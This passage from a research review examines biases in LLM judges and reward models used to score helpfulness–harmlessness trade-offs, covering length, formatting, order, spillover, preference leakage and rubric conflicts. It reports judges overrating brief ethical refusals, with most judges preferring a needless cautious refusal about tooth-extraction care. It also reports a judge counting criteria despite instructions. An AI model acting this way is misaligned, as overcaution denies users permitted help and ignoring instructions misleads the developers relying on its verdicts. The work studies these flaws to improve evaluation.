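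One standard correction, the length-controlled win rate, uses a regression that predicts the judge's preferences partly from the difference in length, then removes the length term. Another is to make the answers equally long before judging. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 news articles, and four judges chose the longer summary in 74% of the pairs they decided. The researchers then had each draft revised until it was close to a fixed length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, although the average gap between winner and loser was now about one word.

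Both corrections cause problems for refusals. A refusal is short because it withholds information, so removing the effect of length also hides part of the real loss of helpfulness. Forcing refusals to a fixed length would make the policy pad them. It seems safer to control for length only among answers that comply, and to report the refusal rate separately.

### Formatting, apologies and refusals

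Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. When two answers had the same content but only one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text), Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the formatted answer was +0.76, Claude Sonnet 4's was +0.68 and GPT-4o's was +0.10. People may also find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik had two annotators judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o, though 30 pairs is a small sample.

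Helpful answers are more likely than refusals to contain lists and headings, so this bias also moves the helpfulness end of the frontier outward. It could also change how methods rank if one trains a policy to format its answers and another doesn't. GPT-4o is nearly neutral, which is mildly reassuring about the GAPO and MGDA-Decoupled results, since both used it as the judge.

An apology can have a similar effect on the harmlessness axis. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer and asked LLM judges which version was safer. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology, while Command R mostly chose the one without it. The effect was smaller in realistic comparisons between two models, where adding the apology to one model's answers raised its win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the 11 judges. A policy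 that apologises and then complies would therefore appear safer than it is, much like the responses in the WildGuard experiment that began with a refusal and that Qwen3Guard misjudged.

These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persists. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu request for ways to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because it discussed ethics.

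Judges may also overrate real refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that LLM judges rate refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than human users do, but found no such gap for refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of real-time data. This bias raises the scores of brief ethical refusals, while length bias lowers them. Their combined effect could raise or lower scores at the harmless end of a frontier, depending on the judge.

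Agreement between judges does not rule out a shared bias. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was a refusal, with a kappa of about 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed only coarsely on quality, and the researchers dropped that measure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found the most stable agreement on visible features such as refusal. Two judges could therefore give very similar harmlessness scores because both notice refusals, even if neither can tell a necessary refusal from a needless one.

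Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduces the formatting bias but leaves most of it. In Soumik's tests, the bias fell from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. Stripping the formatting before judging is cheaper and more direct, but it also removes any real benefit the formatting had for readers.

Retraining the judge has helped only a little with these cues. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge in three stages, one of which used examples with superficial changes, such as a different answer order, length or format. The full model agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of a test set, and a version trained without that stage agreed on 75.7%.

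### Answer order

When a judge compares two answers, its choice may depend on which one comes first, and this seems to happen mostly when the judge can't otherwise tell which is better. Zarei and colleagues showed judges each pair of length-controlled summaries in both orders and made them pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed the choice on 24% of pairs for the most stable combination of judge and prompt layout, and on 53% for the least stable.

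In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs. With the article at the bottom, it did so on only 7%, and more often chose whichever came second.

Soumik found almost no order bias in five recent judges, but tested them on identical answers, which can hide the bias. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results, GPT-4o had no order bias when the two answers were the same, presumably because it recognised them as a tie. When the answers came from different models, the order shifted win rates by 15 points. Neighbouring policies on a frontier usually write similar but not identical answers, so order bias probably most affects the comparisons that determine the frontier's finer shape.

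If a method's answers always appear in the position the judge favours, its whole frontier moves outward. Judging every pair in both orders removes that advantage but makes real differences between policies look smaller than they are. Suppose a policy wins 70% of the pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. On the other pairs, the order decides the verdict, so each side gets one win. The policy's measured win rate is then 65% if order decides 24% of pairs and 59% if it decides 53%.

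The blurring can also differ between objectives. Zarei and colleagues had the judges assess four criteria separately and write an analysis before each verdict, and let them call the summaries equal. Swapping the order of the summaries still changed the verdict on a median of 43% of pairs for informativeness, but only 4% for fluency, where the judges often called the summaries equal. If the two axes of a frontier differed this much, one would be compressed far more than the other.

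Combining the written analysis with the "equal" option reduced order-related disagreement by 44–65% in every setting, but the judges consistently picked a winner on only 9–29% of pairs. On the 83 prompts in GAPO's harmlessness test, that would leave between 7 and 24 prompts to distinguish two policies. When the judges gave a single overall preference, adding the "equal" option by itself increased disagreement in six of the eight settings, often because a judge called a pair equal in one order and chose a winner in the other.

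Treating every inconsistent pair as a tie can also discard correct verdicts. In Soumik's tests, this rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing. On ordinary MT-Bench questions, combining the rule with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5%. But its formatting bias rose slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73, so a judge's agreement with people can improve while a particular bias remains.

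### Spillover between objectives

A judge asked to score harmlessness may also respond to how helpful the answer is. Psychologists call the similar tendency in human raters, whose general impression influences their separate scores, a halo effect. This is a particular problem for a frontier because it changes how strongly the objectives appear to conflict.

Take true helpfulness h and true harmlessness s, and suppose each of the judge's scores picks up a fraction of the other quality:

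h′ = h + a·s and s′ = s + b·h.

The covariance between the two scores is then

Cov(h′, s′) = (1 + ab)·Cov(h, s) + b·Var(h) + a·Var(s).

When a and b are positive, the last two terms raise the covariance. If the two qualities vary equally and have a correlation of −0.65, the rank correlation between MAESTRO's two training scorers, a spillover of 0.2 in each direction changes the measured correlation to −0.35. A spillover of about 0.37 makes the objectives look unrelated. Negative fractions have the opposite effect. For example, a judge that treats detail as a sign of danger would make helpfulness and harmlessness look more opposed than they are.

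Spillover can also take policies off the frontier. In the opening example, B scored 6 on both objectives, and C scored 3 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness. If the judge's harmlessness score were 60% harmlessness and 40% helpfulness, both policies would get 6.0 for harmlessness. B would then dominate C, although C is safer. Tan and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with the DeepSeek judge scoring the harmlessness specialist below PLC on both axes.

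Essay grading is a good way to measure spillover because graders give several scores to the same text. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges grade 977 Portuguese essays on five skills, then measured how strongly each judge's five scores still moved together after allowing for differences in essay quality and judges' strictness. For six inexpensive judges, using a separate request for each skill instead of one request for all five cut the median correlation by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, though one of the six did not improve. It is unresolved whether people show less spillover than LLM judges, because Sunkavalli's two comparisons with trained human graders disagreed.

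Separate requests can't help if the instructions themselves mix the objectives, as the harmlessness prompts in the PLC and GAPO evaluations did. Rewriting those instructions would work better than adding calls.

Spillover also makes an older result harder to interpret. Feuer and colleagues asked judges for an overall verdict and scores for style, safety, conciseness and other criteria. Across the models they tested, style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall verdict (averaged over four judges), compared with 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They concluded that judges put style first, but the judges gave all the scores in one response, so a good overall impression may have raised the style scores instead. Rewriting answers in a sarcastic tone cut the score by 96%, which is better evidence that style influences the verdict.

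#### Strictness and new versions

Sunkavalli's judges also differed in strictness. Their average scores for the same essays spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, even though their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

A judge's strictness matters most when a plot mixes scores from different judges or versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. If a paper scores its own method with a new version of a judge but copies its rivals' scores from an earlier paper, the change of version alone could move an entire frontier. Rescoring every method's saved answers with one version avoids this.

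### Preference for related models

An LLM judge may favour text it wrote, but recent measurements of this self-preference are mixed. Zarei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b both to write summaries and to judge them, and found no overall self-preference compared with the other judges. Soumik found that judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently favour their own model family. Stronger judges do not necessarily avoid the problem, since Soumik's review describes *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) as finding no strong link between self-preference and capability.

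When every policy on a plot comes from the same starting model, the judge's self-preference should shift them all by a similar amount. Self-preference matters more when the judge's own model, or a close relative, wrote the fixed opponent's answers, because every policy's win rate would then be too low and small differences between policies would be harder to detect.

Training data can carry a subtler version of the bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the same model, or a related one, both writes the training data and judges the result. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained one copy of the small model Mistral-7B on each set of answers. Both larger models then judged the two copies against each other.

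Their leakage score is the difference between a copy's win rate under the related judge and its average win rate under both judges, as a percentage of that average. If a copy wins 60% of comparisons under the related judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%. The last column below converts each score into a win rate for two copies that would otherwise be evenly matched.

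| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score | Win rate under the related judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% | 60% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% | 61% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% |

Choosing a judge from a different series of the same family removed most of the effect here. But leakage is hard to predict. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were both the writers and the judges, Mistral-7B's score was −0.1%, which means there was essentially no leakage.

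The judges could not reliably recognise text from the models trained on their own answers, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on recognition. A small classifier could identify which training set a response came from 82% of the time, which suggests that the larger models passed on their style. Rewriting the responses supports this. In a later run with the GPT and Gemini pair, the leakage score was 17.5% before rewriting, 9.0% after removing style and 9.8% after removing formatting.

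Leakage would distort a frontier most when it affects only some methods. If one method fine-tunes its specialists on GPT-4o's answers and another uses human preference data, a GPT-4o judge may shift the first method's whole frontier outward. If both methods use the same data, the effect should largely cancel when the judge compares them, though both may still score too high against an unrelated baseline.

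Training on AI-made preference labels produced less leakage than training on AI-written answers. The leakage score was 5.2% when the larger models only chose between pairs of answers and the small model learned from those choices through DPO. This setup is closer to how a reward model learns from AI-labelled data, but Li, Sun and colleagues did not test reward models.

Telling the judge to avoid favouring related models didn't reduce the bias. On a set of human-labelled comparisons, the judge's mistakes favoured a related model more often than an unrelated one, by 17.8 points before the instruction and 18.3 after it. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but this requires extra labelled data.

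### Errors that evaluators share

In the earlier safety experiments, other judges missed many of the harmful responses that Jev missed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured this kind of overlap more broadly in September, comparing LLM judges with decision models. A decision model, such as Jev, returns probabilities for a fixed set of permitted answers and writes no explanation. In October, the researchers added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

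Each decision model was compared with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 human-labelled judgments. For each decision model, the 12 most confident errors were selected from each of seven sets of graded criteria, or 84 errors in all. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on those items.

| Decision model | LLM verdicts repeating its confident errors | Expected if errors were independent |
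|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected figures already allow for general strictness, because they come from how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. Having the judges read a whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time made little difference, so separate prompts, which help with spillover, don't seem to make errors more independent.

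Some of these "errors" are disputable. The human label was usually a rounded average of several ratings, and the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had multiple ratings. Still, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

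Shared training data may be part of the cause. The Decider's training set includes HelpSteer2's human labels and examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the LLM judges. Jev's training data are undisclosed. Rao and Callison-Burch also consider other explanations, such as rating conventions that the human raters knew but the judges' instructions omitted. Their data can't separate these possibilities.

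When errors are this similar, a judge's agreement adds almost no evidence that a reward model's ranking is right. Suppose a reward model has an 80% chance of ranking two policies correctly, and a judge confirms 97% of its correct rankings. If the judge also confirmed half of the wrong ones, agreement would raise the chance that the ranking is right to 89%. If it confirmed 96% of the wrong ones, the chance would stay at 80%. The 96% figure applies only to Jev's most confident errors. The rate for two scorers on a frontier is probably lower, but nobody has measured it for the reward models in these studies.

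Agreement between evaluators therefore deserves less weight when they are related. Tan and colleagues' reward models were built on GPT-2 and trained on human choices, so they have no obvious tie to the DeepSeek judge, and their agreement that PLC ranks first is fairly informative. The MGDA-Decoupled evaluation is more exposed to shared bias because GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback determined the "golden" answers, and GPT-4o, a related model, then judged the policies against them.

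## How evaluators settle conflicts between objectives

Two evaluators with none of the biases described so far could still choose different policies from the same frontier. In the opening example, policy A (8 for helpfulness, 3 for harmlessness) has a higher weighted total than policy B (6 on both) only if helpfulness gets more than 60% of the weight. An evaluator needs a priority between the objectives, as well as the scores, to choose between the two policies.

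### Where each evaluator gets its priority

In a weighted sum, whoever declares the weights decides which objectives take priority. Anyone can inspect the weights, but their effect depends on the units each scorer uses.

A reward model trained on overall choices learns how to prioritize objectives from something close to a vote among its annotators. Suppose two annotators give helpfulness a weight of 0.65 and a third gives it 0.1. Two of the three choose response A over response B, so the reward model learns to score A higher. But B is better at the annotators' average weight of 0.47. Because the reward model learns only from the choices, its priority can differ from the annotators' average.

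The size of the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers is also ambiguous. If 70% of annotators always want the more detailed answer and 30% always want the shorter one, the detailed answer scores 0.85 higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. The gap is the same if every annotator is nearly indifferent and picks the detailed answer 70% of the time.

Users often seem to be divided over everyday requests. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested seven reward models on creative and everyday requests from LMArena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. The models matched the users' choices only 60% to 69% of the time, although their accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test more concerned with correctness, ranged from 59% to 84%. Jia and colleagues conclude that users have no unified preference for a model to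 learn. Careless voting would also keep accuracy low, but two annotators who reread 50 of the pairs found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases, so users could often reasonably have preferred either one.

The choice of priority can nearly reverse a ranking. When Jia and colleagues ranked 12 chatbots with a scorer instructed to prioritize in-depth analysis, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. When the same scorer was instructed to prioritize concise answers, the two models swapped places, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.83.

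When an LLM judge is asked for an overall verdict, the prompt can set which objective takes priority. RACO's evaluation prompt, for example, instructed GPT-5.1 to put harmlessness first. Many prompts list several qualities but give no rule for trading them off, and the judge then usually picks a winner using some default of its own.

### Testing whether a rubric picks a winner

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge picks a winner that the rubric doesn't determine and leaves out the extra premise that would justify the choice. The term describes only the verdict, not what happens inside the judge.

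In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A says to walk or take the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria, and each answer passes two of them.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
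| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total for A / B | | | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.70 |

Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, and so is every weighting between them. A leads by 0.40 under the first and trails by 0.40 under the second, so two careful judges could apply this rubric perfectly and disagree.

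The interval test generalises the example. Let x_k be A's score minus B's on criterion k, and let W be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The test computes the smallest and largest values of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

over every weighting in W. If the smallest value is above zero, A wins under every allowed weighting. If the largest is below zero, B does. Otherwise the rubric supports no winner. When the rubric limits the weights only through minimums, maximums and similar linear conditions, two standard optimisation problems (linear programs) find the two ends of the interval.

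A rough statement of priorities is often enough to choose between two options. In the travel example, a rule that the first two criteria must carry at least 60% of the weight would make A's lead at least 0.20. For policies A and B on the frontier, A's lead is 5w − 3, where w is the weight on helpfulness. If a developer will consider values of w from 0.3 to 0.5, A's lead runs from −1.5 to −0.5, so B wins. If the range is 0.5 to 0.7, the lead runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so either policy could win.

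Pan and colleagues prove that narrowing the set of allowed weights can let the test decide more pairs but never reverses a verdict. They also prove that any rule that decides more pairs than this test will pick some winners that score lower than the other answer under at least one allowed weighting. If every weight is above zero, the test picks the Pareto-dominant answer whenever there is one. But the test assumes that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, so a veto or an absolute priority for harmlessness needs a separate rule.

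They recommend identified-first evaluation, which begins with this test. When the rubric leaves a pair undecided, the evaluator may add a premise, such as equal weights, but must record it. Their audits of human ratings found that a verdict could follow its rule exactly and still be wrong for the rater, so a separate check then compares the verdicts with those of the people whose preferences matter.

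### Judges that count criteria

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple tasks, such as addition and unit conversion, to find out what judges do when a rubric doesn't settle which answer is better. The five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. Software can check all five, so the component scores aren't in dispute. Of 4,200 pairs of answers, 2,566 have a dominant answer, 289 are equal on every criterion, and 1,345 are conflicts.

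One conflict involves two answers to a question about whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both are correct and properly formatted, and both contain the required word. The first includes the two required supporting facts but exceeds the nine-word limit, while the second stays within the limit but omits one of the facts.

In the main test, the judges saw only a list of five entries showing which answer each criterion favoured, not the answers themselves. Their instructions were to pick a winner only if one answer dominated, to return "underdetermined" for conflicts, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting. Six open-weight models without step-by-step reasoning handled every dominance and equality case correctly, but each named a winner in some conflicts.

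| Judge | Conflicts given a winner | Same answer chosen after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81% | 176 of 1,345 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22% | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 18% | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10% | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 9% | 0 |

Much of GLM's high rate is order bias, since on 766 pairs it picked the first answer in both orders. The last column excludes such cases, leaving 577 stable choices across the six judges. All 577 favoured the answer that won on more criteria, which is the majority rule the prompt had forbidden. On the 518 conflicts where both answers won on the same number of criteria, no judge made a stable choice.

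Counting criteria gives each one equal weight, so the result depends on how the objectives were divided into criteria, even though counting may look neutral. If a rubric lists accuracy, completeness and tone separately but mentions harm only once, a judge that counts will prefer a dangerous answer that is better on the first three criteria, by three to one. Splitting harm into three criteria would remove that advantage without changing either answer.

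The violations are easy to prevent in a setting this simple, where a few lines of code would apply the rule without errors. When Pan and colleagues turned on reasoning for three models and tested every combination of the five entries, the models named an unsupported winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. In one of those, the output noted a four-to-one conflict but still gave the majority's answer. Prompt layout also mattered. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79% of conflicts presented as a list of labels, compared with 8% of those presented as a table with one row per criterion.

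But few real evaluations include such a rule. On 849 of the conflicts, Pan and colleagues showed the six judges the answers themselves and asked only which was better overall, with ties allowed. The judges picked a winner 97% to 100% of the time. Their instructions allowed this, but it shows that judges given an ordinary prompt rarely say when the rubric doesn't settle a conflict.

#### A frontier judge on full answers

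OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger judge, evaluated 200 conflicts as full text in both orders, for a total of 400 judgments. With the explicit rule, it named no winners. When the prompt left the trade-off open and asked for the five component comparisons and an overall assessment, it named a winner in 176 judgments, even though its own component comparisons showed a conflict each time. In 119 of those 176, or 29.8% of all 400, it gave no premise for resolving the conflict.

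GPT-6.1-sol also counted the criteria favoring each answer. It named a winner in 5% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66% of those split two to one, and 96% of those split four to one. Whenever it named a winner in an uneven split, it chose the answer favored by more criteria.

The 29.8% figure probably makes the problem look harder to fix than it is. The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, and 52 of the 119 replies contained only the component comparisons and a verdict. Requiring the judge to state its premise might well eliminate most cases where the premise is missing. Publishing the component comparisons would also help, since readers could then see which option won more of them.

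GPT-6.1-sol was more forthcoming but no more cautious on ordinary chatbot answers. Pan and colleagues gave it 73 pairs on which four people had agreed which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. When they left the trade-off open, it reported conflicts in 37 judgments and named a winner in 36 of them, stating a premise in 29.

The explicit rule stopped GPT-6.1-sol from naming a winner when its own scores showed a conflict. But it still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments on pairs that all four people saw as conflicts, because it had scored at least one quality differently from them and its scores showed no conflict. No aggregation rule can correct this, because the disagreement is in the component scores.

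### Agreement on qualities, disagreement on the winner

Two evaluators may disagree overall because they see the answers differently or because they give different weight to the same differences. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes, which they call perception and prioritisation. They asked 21 LLM judges for overall verdicts on 50,013 pairs of answers and for separate comparisons on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and caution.

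One analysis compared every pair among 19 judges, excluding two with severe order bias, on the attributes where each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Pairs agreed on 91.9% of these attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners.

Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 pairs that had divided the judges, agreeing with one another on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. In one pair, a user says that "yes" now means "no" and vice versa, and asks whether the chatbot understands. One answer says yes and restates the rule. The other accepts the rule for a game but warns that it could cause confusion elsewhere. All seven found the first answer more direct and the second more qualified, yet four preferred the first, two preferred the second and one abstained.

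Another pair is closer to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A user asks how to look after themselves following a tooth extraction. One answer recommends flossing and not letting the mouth get too dry, while the other declines to give medical advice and suggests seeing a professional. All seven people found the first answer more specific, and six found the second more cautious. Four preferred the specific answer, two preferred the cautious one, and one abstained. But 13 of the 21 LLM judges chose the cautious answer.

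The human figures come from a small set that the researchers selected, with only two or three attributes shown per pair, so 92.8% is probably higher than agreement would be on a random sample. But Pan and colleagues found something similar in their 73 pairs, where raters who agreed about all three qualities chose opposite winners overall on 7 of the 23 conflicts.

Some of the disagreement still arises because judges perceive the answers differently, including on important attributes such as factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Because factual disputes have a right answer, changing the judges' priorities won't settle them.

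To measure each judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted its overall choices from its attribute comparisons. The two halves of a judge's data gave very similar weights (reliability of 0.91 or more), but the weights differed considerably between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. The differences remained when every judge's weights were fitted using the same set of attribute comparisons. Even related models differed. Gemma-3-27B weights empathy above correctness, while its successor, Gemma-4-31B, weights instruction adherence above correctness. Upgrading a judge could therefore change which policy looks best even if the new version scores every quality the same way.

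### How well judges follow a stated criterion

Scoring each criterion separately solves the problem of unstated priorities only if the judge can keep the criteria apart. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that judge answers about images. Each model compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, and people had labelled which answer was better on each criterion. The best model, o4-mini, matched the human labels on every criterion for 32.8% of open-ended items and 53.2% of reasoning items.

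These figures sound worse than they are. An open-ended item has about 3.3 criteria, and o4-mini was right on about 70% of individual criteria, so it would get around 30% of items entirely right if its errors were independent. The researchers also selected hard cases by dropping every pair on which three strong judges agreed about the overall winner and mostly keeping pairs with conflicting criteria.

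The results on conflicts matter more for a frontier. When people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a second, o4-mini matched both choices 43% of the time on open-ended items. Independent errors would give about 49%, so there may have been slight spillover from one criterion to another. UnifiedReward, one of the judges trained on overall preferences, showed much more spillover, mostly picking the same winner for every criterion. It was right on 55% of individual criteria but matched only 8% of conflicts, compared with the 30% that independent errors would give.

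Training on overall verdicts wasn't always this harmful. Xiong and colleagues compared three judges trained this way with their shared base model. Two of the three were somewhat better than the base model at noticing when criteria conflicted on open-ended items, but all three were worse at it on reasoning items. A judge that does well on a benchmark of overall preferences may therefore be a poor choice for component scores.

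These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better. GPT-6.1-sol got all five TradeoffBench comparisons right in 351 of 400 conflicts, although the benchmark's criteria are much more clear-cut than creativity or visual grounding.

#### Drift towards the crowd

Judges can also drift back towards popular preferences when a prompt states less popular ones. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o read pairs of LMArena answers and write two sets of criteria for each pair, one justifying each answer. They then asked judges to choose according to one set at a time, so the criteria favoured the answer the original user had picked in half of the test items and the answer the user had rejected in the other half.

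GPT-4.1 followed the stated criteria 95.7% of the time when those criteria agreed with the user's choice and 89.3% when they opposed it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%, so its error rate more than tripled. Jia and colleagues suggest that these models learned the crowd's average preferences in training and deviate from stated criteria when the two conflict.

Alternatively, the opposing criteria may have been worse. If the rejected answer had few real merits, GPT-4o may have struggled to write criteria that the answer clearly satisfied. But small models that Jia and colleagues trained on such criteria did about equally well in both directions, with the 4-billion-parameter version scoring 97.0% and 97.5%. The opposing criteria therefore contained enough information to identify the intended answer, unless the trained models had learned quirks of GPT-4o's writing. Drift towards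 the crowd's preference seems more likely, though both judges still followed the instructions most of the time.

A judge's drift toward what most users prefer would affect the less popular weightings on a frontier most. For example, if most users dislike refusals, a judge told to consider only harmlessness may still mark cautious answers down a little, which makes the harmlessness end of the frontier look worse.

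Jia and colleagues also tested mixed sets, in which a minority of the criteria favoured the other answer. Accuracy fell to 72.1% for GPT-4.1 and 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result is harder to interpret because the labels weight every criterion equally. A judge that gave the minority criteria more weight would be marked wrong, even though no one had told it to weight them equally. The paper states that it uses equal weights, but the test still measures agreement with majority voting as well as the ability to follow criteria.

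### Overall verdicts or separate scores

The best argument for overall verdicts is that people use whole answers, and a list of criteria always leaves something out. An answer can be accurate, polite and harmless but still miss the point of the question. Qualities also interact in ways that a fixed set of weights can't express. For example, extra detail may add a lot to a correct answer but nothing to a wrong one.

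Results from Cao and colleagues give this argument some support. When they adapted judges to human and benchmark preferences, fine-tuning on all the available overall labels beat reweighting the judges' attribute comparisons for three of the four models tested, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The gaps are small but suggest that overall choices contain information that 87 attributes and one set of weights per dataset don't capture.

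With only 256 labels per dataset, reweighting separate scores beat fine-tuning for all four models. With all the labels, reweighting raised average accuracy across the 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. Naming the six most important attributes in the prompt also raised accuracy, but it gave less control over priorities. The fitted priorities moved towards the target for three models but away from it for Qwen3.5-4B, even as that model's accuracy improved.

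An overall judge's priorities may also shift with the wording of what it reads. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied travel plans for groups of two to eight people who wanted different things. They reworded each plan 55 ways without changing its content and measured how much the scores varied. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical text the same score every time, so any variation came from the wording.

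| How Gemini 3 Flash scored the plan | Variance, two travellers | Variance, eight travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| A score per traveller, weights chosen by the judge | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| A score per traveller, equal fixed weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Separate scores with fixed weights were much steadier for large groups, but the overall score was slightly steadier for pairs. Most frontiers have two or three objectives, so the result for pairs may be more relevant, although Zheng and colleagues studied conflicts between people, not between qualities of an answer. When the judge chose the weights, changes in them explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in its scores. Most of the rest came from estimates of how satisfied each traveller would be, which fixed weights can't steady.

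Shifting weights affect some policies more than others. If the weight on helpfulness rises by δ, a policy's total changes by δ times its helpfulness score minus its harmlessness score, so a rise of 0.05 adds 0.25 to policy A's total, takes 0.25 from C's (3 for helpfulness, 8 for harmlessness) and leaves B's unchanged. An overall judge whose weights shift would therefore be least reliable about the specialized policies at the two ends of a frontier.

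Separate scores are more useful than overall verdicts for comparing frontiers because readers with different priorities can apply their own weights to the same scores. An overall verdict helps only readers who share the judge's priority, and they can't tell whether they share it unless someone states what it is. Overall verdicts are more useful once a developer has settled on a priority and has to choose a policy to release.

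Researchers who collect both kinds of evidence can also tell what sort of disagreement they have found. If an overall judge prefers A to B, its choice is consistent with the scores and implies a weight of more than 60% on helpfulness. If it prefers policy D, which scores 5 on both objectives, to B, no positive weights can explain the choice. Either the component scores are wrong, the verdict is wrong, or the judge is responding to a quality that isn't on the plot.

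## Which evaluator agrees better with human trade-off judgments

Neither reward models nor LLM judges clearly agree better with people, and most of the evidence concerns which answers are better overall and doesn't measure trade-offs. The comparison depends on which human judgment the evaluator must match. People can compare answers on one quality, choose the better of two whole answers, or rank a set of policies through many such choices. An evaluator that matches people on one of these tasks may not match them on another. In a 2024 test, one reward model picked the answer users preferred only 57% of the time, yet ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as the users did.

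### Comparisons on a single quality

People agree more often about separate qualities than about which answer is better overall. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers who compared answers on helpfulness and harmlessness separately agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When other comparisons of the same kind asked for a single overall preference, agreement was 61.7%. The researchers also spot-checked the workers' labels, and approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

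Reward models trained on the separate comparisons matched the workers' labels 74% of the time for helpfulness and 70% for harmlessness. These figures are higher than the workers' agreement with one another, which may look impossible. But suppose each worker independently picks the majority's favourite with probability p. Two workers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 69.0% implies that p is about 0.81, so a scorer that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single worker 81% of the time. The same calculation gives a maximum of 79% for safety and 74% for the overall preference. If every pair was equally hard and each label came from one worker, the reward models were 7 or 8 points below the best possible result.

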